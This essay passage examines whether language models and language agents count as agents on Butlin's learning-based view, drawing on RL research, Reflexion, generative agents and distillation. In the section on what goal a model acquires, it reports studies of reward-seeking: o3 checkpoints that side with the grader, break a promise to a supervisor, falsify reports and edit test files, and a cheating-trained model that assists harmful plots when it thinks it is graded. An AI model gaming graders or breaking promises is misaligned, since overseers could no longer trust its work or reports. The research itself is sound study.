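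The Bayesian reading also doesn't cover all current training, since Mistral, a French AI company, dropped the penalty when it trained its reasoning model Magistral in 2025. A looser version of the idea is that reinforcement learning selects among characters a pretrained model could already play. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, allows that weak reinforcement learning can look like this, for instance when a model becomes more careful or more deferential. But under strong reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read, which we wouldn't expect if training only shifted the model from one human character toward another.

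That evidence is stronger against the picture of characters than against the formula. When β is 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's odds by about 22,000 relative to a reply with a reward of 0. So even the ideal posterior can give high probability to text that the original model would almost never have written.

### What spreads during training

Even so, reinforcement learning has to start from things the model sometimes does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In the simplest case, the change in how common a trait is depends on the covariance between the trait and success. Take the four answers with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the first and last answers begin with an apology, the covariance between apologising and the advantage is 0.5, and apologies become more common. If the first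 two begin with an apology, the covariance is 0, and training favours neither more apologies nor fewer. If no answer contains an apology, training can't make apologies more common, however much reward they would have earned.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a real training programme. It predicts how behaviours will spread from how common they are before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives them. Applied to the reward itself, the equation is:

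dR/dt = κησ_R

R is the average reward, κη is a constant for the training method, and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same question. On a pass-or-fail task, σ_R is 0.5 if the model passes half the time, 0.3 if it passes 90% of the time, and 0 if it always passes or always fails. Learning therefore slows as the answers become equally good, and can't begin if they are all equally bad. With the constant fitted on one run, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs.

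Reinforcement learning may still produce agency even if it only makes existing behaviour more common. Learning from results always needs some behaviour to start with. The bird could learn to peck at red pellets only because it was already pecking at things. On the instrumental view, agency depends on why the behaviour continues.

Hitchhiking is a more serious complication. In the example, apologies spread because they happened to occur in the correct answers, even if they did nothing to make those answers correct, much as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping without helping it. Over many groups of answers, accidental links should mostly average out, but a lasting link between a useless habit and a useful one would not. So reinforcement learning could make a language model an agent while also giving it habits that aren't actions on Butlin's view. To tell such habits from actions, researchers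 would have to remove the habit and see whether the reward fell.

### What goal does the model acquire?

On Butlin's account, a system that learns in this way has the goal of getting more reward, but it need not have any idea of reward. DQN, for example, pursues a high score without representing the program that awards it. Højmark and colleagues studied a more specific property they call reward-seeking, which is the extent to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

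This is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, totalling about 20 million tokens per copy. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the company's leaders prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each side wants, never how AI models respond, so the copies can't imitate an example.

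The two copies then wrote code. If the first used double quotation marks much more than the second, the model was following the grader. The researchers had to give the grader and somebody else conflicting preferences. In early trials with documents about only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell which authority a model was following.

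They applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run, so later versions had probably not merely become more responsive to documents in general.

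A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
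| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The models that had learned to edit test files also became more responsive to the grader. On short coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

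These experiments resemble the earlier case in which the reward for a4 disappeared and only the system with a model of its environment changed its behaviour at once. The late version of o3 learned about the grader's preferences from documents, without earning any reward for acting on them, and its behaviour changed greatly. That is some evidence that it acts for reasons, in Butlin's sense, and not just from habits that reward has strengthened.

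The evidence comes from only one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the original model, perhaps because the documents made honesty more prominent. But an effect that is the same in both copies can't explain the gap between them, and it would have to become much larger during reinforcement learning to explain the trend.

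Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general framework for studying such trends, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that variety in training is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. If they are divided among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 100 chances to grow stronger, compared with about 10 if there are 100 kinds. Asking what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 updates however they are divided, so this habit can become more common than the tricks even if it starts out much rarer.

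The argument depends on learning in one task carrying over to others, and it applies to any widely useful skill as well as to reward-seeking. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic is also useful across many tasks. Varied training could therefore favour honest general skills along with attention to graders, and which grows faster is an empirical question.

How far reward-seeking carries over to other tasks also seems to depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on many kinds of graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get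 it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. So reinforcement learning can give a model a goal that governs its behaviour only when the situation looks like a test.

None of this is needed for minimal agency. A model that reliably earned reward without representing its grader would qualify on the same grounds as DQN. Reward-seeking isn't enough to qualify, either. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please graders. They had the model play that part, kept the transcripts in which it succeeded, and trained it to reproduce them. This was supervised learning, yet on one coding task the resulting model showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users. The contrastive test can identify what a model is responding to, but not whether the response came from the kind of learning Butlin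 requires.

The results also raise a problem for Butlin's account of goals. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing system that earned its reward by collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Since its training promoted reward from coins, Butlin's account seems to imply that it has the goal of getting that reward and makes a mistake when it runs past a coin. From its behaviour, we would more naturally say that it is trying to reach the right-hand end. Two language models could likewise have earned the same rewards in training, one by trying to satisfy its grader and the other by trying to do what its developers wanted. Butlin's account would give both the same goal, even though only one of them would keep its promise.

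## Do memory, tools and stored goals make a language model an agent?

Companies normally stop changing a language model's weights once they release it, so anything a language agent learns afterwards has to be stored outside the weights, usually in a text file. Butlin's later wording of the criterion seems to allow for this. But a file can record what happened without changing what the system does next, so whether the agent meets the criterion depends on how the software uses the file.

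### Generative agents

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a small virtual town called Smallville with 25 characters. A single language model, a version of ChatGPT, chose what all of them did, and its weights never changed. The characters differed only in their text, which gave each one a short biography, some goals and a growing list of memories in plain English.

The slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe the loop that runs each character. At every time step, the software puts the character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories into a prompt that asks the model what the character should do next. It then carries out the answer in the town and adds what the character observes to the list of memories.

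There are soon too many memories to fit in the prompt, so the software scores each one for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1, for events such as brushing teeth, to 10, for events such as a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Suppose a character called Isabella needs help with decorations. A memory of this morning's breakfast might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and an older memory of Maria offering to help might score 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.8. The software would give the memory of Maria's offer priority for a place in the prompt.

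Two or three times a day, the software also makes each character "reflect". It shows the model the character's 100 latest memories and prompts it to draw more general conclusions, which join the list and can appear in later prompts.

Park and colleagues gave the character Isabella the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited friends and customers, Maria helped decorate, and news of the party spread through the town. Five of the 12 invited characters came.

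According to the slides, Butlin counts generative agents as agents because memory, reflection and explicit goals together let them learn systematically to select instrumentally valuable outputs. Isabella's party is weak evidence for this, because the prompt said she was planning one, and in the model's training text people who plan parties invite guests. It would be better evidence if she changed her method after a failure, for example by sending invitations in the afternoon after her reflections recorded that guests forget any they receive at breakfast.

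The software makes such a change possible but does little to ensure it. No part of a memory's score measures whether acting on that memory helped. A failed invitation gets into the prompt only if it is recent, striking or on topic, and the model still has to draw a lesson from it. Park and colleagues mainly tested whether the characters were believable, by having 100 people judge their answers to interview questions. They did not focus on whether characters got better at reaching their goals, and a character can be believable while repeating the same mistake. Butlin's verdict seems right about what these systems could learn, but it is much less clear whether they learn it systematically.

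Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They define agents as systems whose goals, as well as actions, are always influenced by their accessible history, their adaptive repertoire and their environment. They conclude that language models are not agents yet, but that the architecture of Park and colleagues, combined with other modules, might produce one. Their mention of goals matters here, because the designers of Smallville fixed the characters' goals, and reflection changed only the memories. Butlin's criterion for agency doesn't require a system to revise its goals. (Whether a stored goal amounts to a desire is a further question.)

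### Reflexion

Noah Shinn and colleagues designed Reflexion, also in 2023, specifically to learn from failure. It works in a cycle:

1. A language model attempts a task.
2. An evaluator checks the attempt, for instance by running unit tests on a program.
3. If the attempt failed, the language model reads a record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software stores the note and puts it in the prompt for the next attempt at the same task.

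One task in a simulated house is to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The system picks up a mug, fails to use the lamp properly and runs out of time. It then writes a note recording where the lamp was and recommending going there first. On the next attempt, it does so and succeeds. Going to the lamp without a mug achieves nothing immediately, so the value of doing so is instrumental. The system goes there first because of how the previous attempt ended.

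Reflexion solved 130 of 134 such household tasks within 12 rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Later models have beaten 91% without any notes, so these figures are now useful only as a comparison. A smaller experiment, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, better isolates the effect of the notes. The model solved 60% by itself, 68% with the full cycle, and 60% when Shinn and colleagues kept the tests but removed the notes.

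According to the slides, Butlin holds that Reflexion is unambiguously an agent, because its designers built it to extract and use information about instrumental value. That seems right, since the cycle runs after every failure, so an improvement is not a single lucky change, and a different failure would have produced a different note. Reflexion also fits the phrase "modifies itself" better than DQN does, because the same language model that acts also writes the notes.

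Reflexion assigns credit in an unusual way, though, because the language model guesses which step caused a failure, and it may guess wrong. But Monte Carlo control also rewards many useless moves along with the useful ones, and a bad note tends to lead to another failure, which prompts another note. More importantly, Reflexion only works where the model can diagnose its failures. On a simulated shopping site, its notes brought no significant improvement, and the researchers gave up after four rounds. So Reflexion can learn systematically on some kinds of task but hardly at all on others.

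Reflexion also discards its lessons when it moves to a new task. ReasoningBank, which Siru Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, saves lessons for use in later tasks. After each task, a language model classifies the attempt as a success or failure without access to the correct answer. It then condenses the attempt into a few general strategies, each with a title, a one-line description and some advice. Before the next task, the software retrieves the strategies that seem most relevant. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%.

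Ouyang and colleagues also compared versions of the system on the shopping tasks. Storing lessons only from successes gave a success rate of 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%. The gain is small, but it is relevant to the criterion because a system that only copied its successful attempts might have learned little about why others failed. The main weakness is that the judge can label a failure as a success, which leads the system to store bad advice as good. The process therefore directly promotes whatever the judge labels a success, much as InstructGPT's training promoted whatever its reward model scored highly.

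### Tools and a goal in the prompt

Many systems that companies sell as agents have none of this machinery. Suppose we give a pretrained model a search tool and a prompt telling it to find the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome. It searches, reads the results, searches again and reports a price. Its outputs affect its inputs, and its goal is written in the prompt, whereas DQN contains no statement of a goal.

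Yet the system may have learned nothing about searching for flights. It searches first because, in existing text, people who want cheap flights search first. If it misses the best price today, that failure won't change what it does when we run it again tomorrow. It might learn from its results within a single run, but learning within the input is a borderline case, and a goal in the prompt doesn't settle whether it counts.

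We could improve the system by adding a line that tells it to also check nearby airports, but the knowledge in that line would be ours, as with the turns programmed into the maze robot. If Reflexion wrote the same line after booking an expensive flight, the line would count towards agency. The two prompts would be identical, and the model would do the same things with both. Anyone who doubts that the line's origin matters to agency is objecting to the learning requirement itself.

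Tools don't count against agency either. A model that learned to use a search tool through reinforcement learning on long tasks qualifies as an agent because of its weights, with or without a memory file.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, think that language agents struggle to meet any criterion of agency. They argue that an agent must at least be something we can pick out from its surroundings and recognise again later. This is difficult with language models because they keep no record from one call to the next, they may answer the same prompt differently each time, and small changes in wording can greatly change their behaviour. Everything they learn about the world also reaches them as text. Perrier and Bennett think that adding a history to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model remains stateless and somebody can shorten or rearrange the history.

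Randomness doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since DQN made some random moves while it learned, and it was still clear which program was playing. Statelessness is a better objection, but it applies only to the model by itself. Reflexion as a whole keeps state in its notes. A brain injury can also remove or scramble a person's memories without showing that they were never the person's own. But this reply works only if the notes are part of the agent, and nothing so far has settled what the agent includes.

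### Which thing is the agent?

When a bird learns to approach red pellets, the same bird learns and acts. With a language model, what learns and what acts can be different things. Training changed the weights, but the same weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once. In Reflexion, the weights stay the same, and the change is in a file that cannot act on its own.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss a closely related question, which they call the individuation problem. They ask which entities associated with language models, if any, we should identify as minds. Their answer may not apply to minimal agency, which doesn't require a mind, but they compare most of the candidates that matter here. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the thing we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we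 can usefully interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. He sets this standard deliberately low, and grants that a robotic vacuum cleaner with a map would meet it (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). His account can therefore help to identify the thing we talk to, but it doesn't show that this thing is an agent on Butlin's view.

In his 2025 paper, Chalmers says he has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. He calls this entity Aura. Suppose that, around the 20th message of a conversation, an ordinary assistant begins to describe itself as a conscious being named Aura and asks the user to save a copy of the conversation. Later the user loses the account, starts again with the same model and coaxes Aura back. This is a good test case because the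 candidates imply different accounts of what happened.

| What we count as the individual | When Aura first appears | When the user coaxes Aura back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | The same individual behaves differently | The same individual does so again |
| The running conversation | The same individual changes character | A different individual develops a similar character |
| The persona, within one conversation | A new individual replaces the assistant | Another new individual appears |
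| The persona, across conversations | Aura takes over from the assistant | Aura returns |
| The whole system with its software | The same system changes character | It depends on what the software kept |

The network is the best candidate for what has learned, because training shaped it. If reinforcement learning rewarded replies that kept people talking, and requests like Aura's had that effect, then the request would be an action of the network, and Aura would be how the network acted. This fits Anthropic's description of language models as like actors or authors who can simulate characters, since an author writes a character's lines. But the network may instead produce the request because machines in stories tend to ask for such things when they wake up, in which case the request isn't an action at all.

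Chalmers argues that the network is not what we talk to, for three reasons that Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A network, understood as a mathematical function, is an abstract object. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. We can answer the first objection by talking about the network as it runs on computers. The other two seem less damaging to the case for minimal agency than to the case for a mind. DQN would still be an agent if we froze its weights after training, and a system can exploit later results without having one coherent character.

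Companies may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each computer handles many conversations at once, so no piece of hardware corresponds to a single conversation. Chalmers therefore looks for a virtual entity that does. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, explains this with his example of an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though machines all over the world run it. Similarly, a "virtual instance" is the network as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware.

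Jonathan Birch thinks that this entity is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer also carries forward the internal results it stored at earlier positions. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens can draw on 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these results resemble mental states, such as a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When a conversation moves to a new server, the same network usually rereads the transcript and rebuilds almost the same results. A different network that takes over in the middle of the line gets only the words and may plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches networks contains one mind after another.

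Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the last. A thread can survive a change of network. Congdon suggests that a message to GPT-5's fast version and the next one to its reasoning version would belong to different threads, but by the definition Congdon quotes, they belong to the same one. Congdon's other example, in which software alternates between two companies' models at every token, is harder to deal with. The text would probably still make sense, but there would be either one individual spread over two unrelated networks or a new individual with every token.

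The instrumental view faces an earlier problem. Training ended before Aura's conversation began, so the conversation didn't learn any of the habits it started with. It inherited them from training, much as the scarlet gilia inherits its behaviour from its ancestors. Butlin could reply that the original criterion requires only that outputs result from a process that includes learning, and doesn't specify what must have learned. But if somebody else's learning is enough, the maze robot might qualify too, provided that its programmer found the route by trial and error. The better reply is that the conversation runs on the same weights that changed in training, but this makes the running network the agent again. The conversation would qualify in its own right only if it learned something along the way, for example if Aura had tried several ways of asking and kept to the one that worked.

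Beckmann and Butlin think that the persona is also a serious candidate, because it can have more consistent values than a conversation does. Their evidence comes largely from work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. A few directions in this activity captured most of the differences between roles. In Gemma 2, four were enough to capture 70% of the variation. The main direction runs from roles close to the usual assistant, like teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. As a conversation brings out an Aura-like character, the model's activity drifts away from the assistant's end. The Aura-like behaviour disappears if researchers stop the drift.

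In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the persona Aura had appeared and edited the stored internal results at the model's own earlier words, shifting them towards the assistant persona without changing the transcript. They then asked the model ten times who it was. Its answers always described it as a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and as a language model with it. Aura therefore persists partly because the model uses stored results from its own earlier words. The persona also seems to be inactive while the model processes the user's messages, so Aura would exist only intermittently, unless being ready to return counts as existing.

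They suggest two ways to count personas. In the first, Aura is a part of this conversation, a new individual that replaced the assistant at around the 20th message. The problem is that Aura has full access to the assistant's memories from the start, and we usually say that a person whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same person. In the second, Aura is the set of mechanisms in the network that produce this character wherever it appears. The user who coaxed Aura back would then be right to think that Aura had returned. But two Auras in separate conversations would share no memories and could believe contradictory things at the same time. This view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, for which there is still little evidence.

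In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the further possibility that characters are minded entities which exist in the conversation itself, even when several models produce it. All of these proposals may help to explain why Aura seems like somebody, but they do less to show that Aura is an agent. Post-training rewards mostly shaped the assistant, and may never have been given for anything that Aura says. Aura can use skills that the network learned while it was being trained as the assistant, such as working through a problem step by step. But asking the user to save the conversation is Aura's own habit, and unless the results of asking shaped that habit, it is no more an action than a useless apology that spread during training. The assistant is therefore a stronger candidate for agency than Aura, even if both are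 equally coherent characters.

In the original conversation, the software around the network does little except store the transcript, so treating the whole system as the agent changes almost nothing. It would matter if the software kept a memory file, because Aura's requests and the user's responses could then affect later conversations, and the system might learn which requests people grant. If the file survived, there would be a stronger case that the system came back than that the persona did.

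Reflexion greatly strengthens the case for treating the whole system as the agent. If each attempt begins with a fresh prompt, the network's internal results from the last attempt are gone, and only the note carries over. On the virtual instance view, each attempt is then a separate individual. The first fails and leaves a note, and the second succeeds by following it. Only the whole system, made up of the network, the notes and the loop, both learns from its own failure and acts on the lesson. So if Butlin was right in 2024 that Reflexion is plainly an agent, that agent is larger than the individual implied by Beckmann and Butlin's argument about stored internal results. The two claims are compatible, because one concerns agency and the other concerns minds, but they make it harder to use agency as a guide to where a mind might be.

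*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. That may be true of identity in general, but Butlin's criterion allows fewer options, because the agent has to include both what the learning changed and what now produces the outputs. For a chatbot that learned by reinforcement learning, that is the running network. For Reflexion, it is the network and its notes. If a company replaced Reflexion's network but kept the notes, the new network would still look for the lamp first because of a failure that happened to the old one. How much of the agent would survive depends on how much of its learning was stored in the notes.

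## Should a system's history matter if its behaviour is the same?

On the instrumental view, one system can be an agent while another is not, even if both would respond identically to every possible input. Butlin accepts this consequence and discusses it using the example of a mimic, a system trained by supervised learning to copy one trained by reinforcement learning.

Suppose DQN has learned to climb the ladder to the room with 100 points. We record its move on every screen and train a second network to predict that move from the screen. After enough training, the second network climbs whenever DQN would. But it learned much as AlexNet did, from labelled examples. During training, its moves never affected which screen came next, and it never received a reward.

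The mimic is a problem for simpler criteria of agency. It meets Dretske's three conditions, since it learned to respond selectively to what is on the screen. Instrumental value also partly explains its moves, because DQN climbs to get the 100 points and the mimic climbs because DQN did. Butlin replies that instrumental value explains only where the mimic's training data came from. The learning itself was insensitive to instrumental value and would have worked the same way on a record of pointless moves.

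This reply identifies how the two histories differ but doesn't explain why the difference should matter for agency. Butlin's account of goals suggests a reason. Suppose DQN never learned to collect one coin near the edge of the screen and always walks past it. This is a mistake for DQN, because its training promoted scoring points. The mimic also walks past the coin, but this is correct for the mimic, because it was trained to copy DQN's moves. Collecting the coin would earn the mimic more points but would be a copying error. So the same move can be a mistake in one system and not in the other. One could object that these standards belong only to the engineers, who wanted points from one network and a good copy from the other. But no engineer wanted anything from a heart, so we would then need another explanation of why a diseased heart is malfunctioning.

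### Distilled language models

Engineers often train one language model to mimic another, a process called distillation. The student model learns to predict the teacher model's answers token by token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes both teachers and students. One model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while re-examining its work.

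DeepSeek used a related model, R1, to produce 800,000 examples for student models to copy. The students had no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained another model, the same size as the 32-billion-weight student, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Trained by reinforcement learning | Trained to copy R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
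| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Far fewer examples can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a student model of this size that reached 61.2% on AIME 2024 after training to imitate 920 of R1's answers. The best of three comparison models trained by reinforcement learning used 17,000 training samples and reached 50.6%.

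The instrumental view therefore seems to imply that the weaker model is an agent and the stronger one is not. That isn't absurd, because agency is not the same as ability, and the students had a larger and more capable model to copy. The comparison between teacher and student is more troubling. Suppose R1 learned to write "wait" because rechecking led to more correct answers, and the student writes it because R1 did. On a problem that appears in none of R1's examples, the student may still stop, find an error in its own working and fix it. On Butlin's view, the teacher's "wait" is an action and the student's is not, although both have the same effect.

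R1's history is also mixed. DeepSeek trained it first on thousands of example conversations, then by reinforcement learning, then on selected answers, and then by reinforcement learning again. Some of R1's habits may therefore be copies too. A copied habit could become an action if later reinforcement learning preserved it because of its results. So a short round of reinforcement learning could begin to turn a student into an agent without visibly changing its behaviour.

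### Can one system inherit another's history?

A company trains one set of weights and then runs copies of it on thousands of machines, most of which took no part in the training. Butlin's claims concern running systems rather than abstract algorithms, so if all these copies are agents, a history of learning must be able to pass from one machine to another with the weights. This raises the question of why it can't also pass to a model trained by distillation, which learns to reproduce the original model's answers. A defender of Butlin could say that copying the weights preserves the structure that rewards shaped, whereas distillation builds a new structure, which may produce the same answers in a different way.

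The type of update doesn't distinguish the two kinds of learning. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning often contains supervised learning. When Q-learning moves an estimate towards R + γQ(s′, a′), it corrects an error much as AlexNet's training does, except that the target comes from later experience.

Some training is both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model can write many answers to a problem and then be trained to predict only the correct ones. This is supervised learning, but it is also the policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested a rule of this kind in *RL's Razor*. The model in our earlier example begins 30% of its answers with "Working:" and is then right 80% of the time, compared with 20% after "Answer:". Correct answers that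 begin with "Working:" therefore make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all its answers, and correct answers that begin with "Answer:" make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So "Working:" begins 63% of the answers we keep, and training moves the model towards that figure because correct answers follow "Working:" more often.

Suppose we train an exact twin of the original model on the same kept answers, in the same order. Its weights change in the same way at every step, so the two models end up identical. The original seems to qualify as an agent because it learned from the results of its own attempts, while the twin only copied. But the only difference is which model wrote the answers, and it is hard to believe that agency depends on this when the twin would have written similar ones.

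We could give the twins the same status by counting the attempts and the selection as part of the process that shaped both. But DQN's learning would then be part of the process that shaped the mimic, so the mimic would qualify too. A narrower rule would let only exact copies inherit a history. The twin has the same weights that the original's attempts produced, so it would inherit the original's history, as would the copies on the company's machines. The mimic and DeepSeek's students would not. This seems the best option for Butlin, although it makes agency depend on how exact a copy is.

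### Does the training method leave a trace?

The dispute would matter less in practice if the two kinds of training always produced different dispositions, and some experiments suggest that they do. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the new variants, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise their training examples.

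*MEM1* (2025) compared a reinforcement-trained model with a supervised one on tasks that combine several questions. The reinforcement-trained model had practised on tasks with two questions, and the supervised model on tasks with one, two and three. On tasks with six questions, with one point for each exact answer, the reinforcement-trained model scored 1.63 out of 6 and the supervised model scored 0.09. On tasks with 16 questions, they scored 1.90 and 0 out of 16.

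Supervised training also tends to erase more of what a model could already do than reinforcement learning does, as both Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and then tested them on unrelated tasks. Supervised training improved the new skill but weakened the old abilities, which reinforcement learning left almost unchanged. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the model's existing habits because it works with answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas outside examples can move the model much further away. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model, that this can happen even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style.

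But these traces depend on the training data as well as the method. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a new model on the answers of a reinforcement-trained one, the new model matched the reinforcement-trained one in the new skill and in how much it forgot. In a small experiment with pictures of digits, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

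The gap on new kinds of problem can close too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained their models without long written reasoning, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that, given suitable data, supervised models can generalise as well as reinforcement-trained ones or better. A comparison by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, bears more directly on the mimic. They trained a model with seven billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and its average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained the same starting model to copy one correct answer per problem from the reinforcement-trained version. The copy did worse than that version on the general tests overall, and scored 19.4 compared with 45.7 on MMLU-Pro,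 a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

However, the reinforcement-trained model had learned from eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised models as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, the gap nearly closed. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts, the supervised models did as well as the reinforcement-trained one or better. These models were trained on the wrong answers as if they were right, so they had no information about which attempts had succeeded. Similar average test scores don't prove that two models would behave alike in every situation, but these results make it doubtful that learning from success and failure always produces a recognisable difference in behaviour.

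A tendency towards reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, would fit the instrumental view better than any of these traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that some reinforcement-trained models seemed more prone to it. But supervised learning can produce this tendency too, as it did in the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned from transcripts to please its grader.

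### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would walk home and greet the person's family without having learned anything. On Butlin's view, Swampman is not immediately an agent. This view is consistent but hard to accept, since Swampman seems to be walking in that direction in order to get home. But we may be wrong to trust this impression, because in every real case the signs that make us call someone an agent come with a history.

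The word "immediately" suggests that Swampman will become an agent after learning something. He might learn, for example, to lift a sticking door because he can then push it open. But the original criterion also requires that the learning process have the function of promoting some form of feedback. Swampman's learning has no such function, because neither evolution nor design produced it. Read strictly, the criterion implies that Swampman would never become an agent, however much he learned. Butlin could avoid this by requiring only that the process reliably promote feedback, which would still exclude a system whose rewards rose by luck.

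### Three accounts of action

The verdict on Swampman follows from Butlin's defining actions by their causal history. Two other accounts define agency by a system's present features. On one, a system is an agent if it can still learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value, and on the other, if it reasons about what to do at the time of the output. The table shows which systems count as agents on each account.

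| System | Right causal history | Can still learn | Reasons in the moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN before its first game | No | Yes | No |
| DQN with its weights frozen | Yes | No | No |
| The mimic with its weights frozen | No | No | No |
| Chess program that plans but never learned | No | No | Yes |
| Distilled reasoning model | No | Only within its input | Probably |
| Swampman at first | No | Yes | Yes |

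The ability to learn matters because two systems that perform equally well today may perform very differently if the world changes. Räz describes a game in which a defender sees an arrow and must move the right way to block an attacker. A learning program gets more than 90% of its moves right. After 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning, and its success rate falls below 10% before recovering. A program with the correct responses built in scores 100% before the reversal and 0% from then on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also emphasize continuing change in their proposed account, in which an agent's actions must keep influencing the factors that shape its later actions and goals.

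But recovery can't be enough for agency. Räz also considers a program with a rule to switch moves whenever one fails. This program recovers too, but Räz denies that it is an agent, because its designers anticipated every situation and fixed the response to each.

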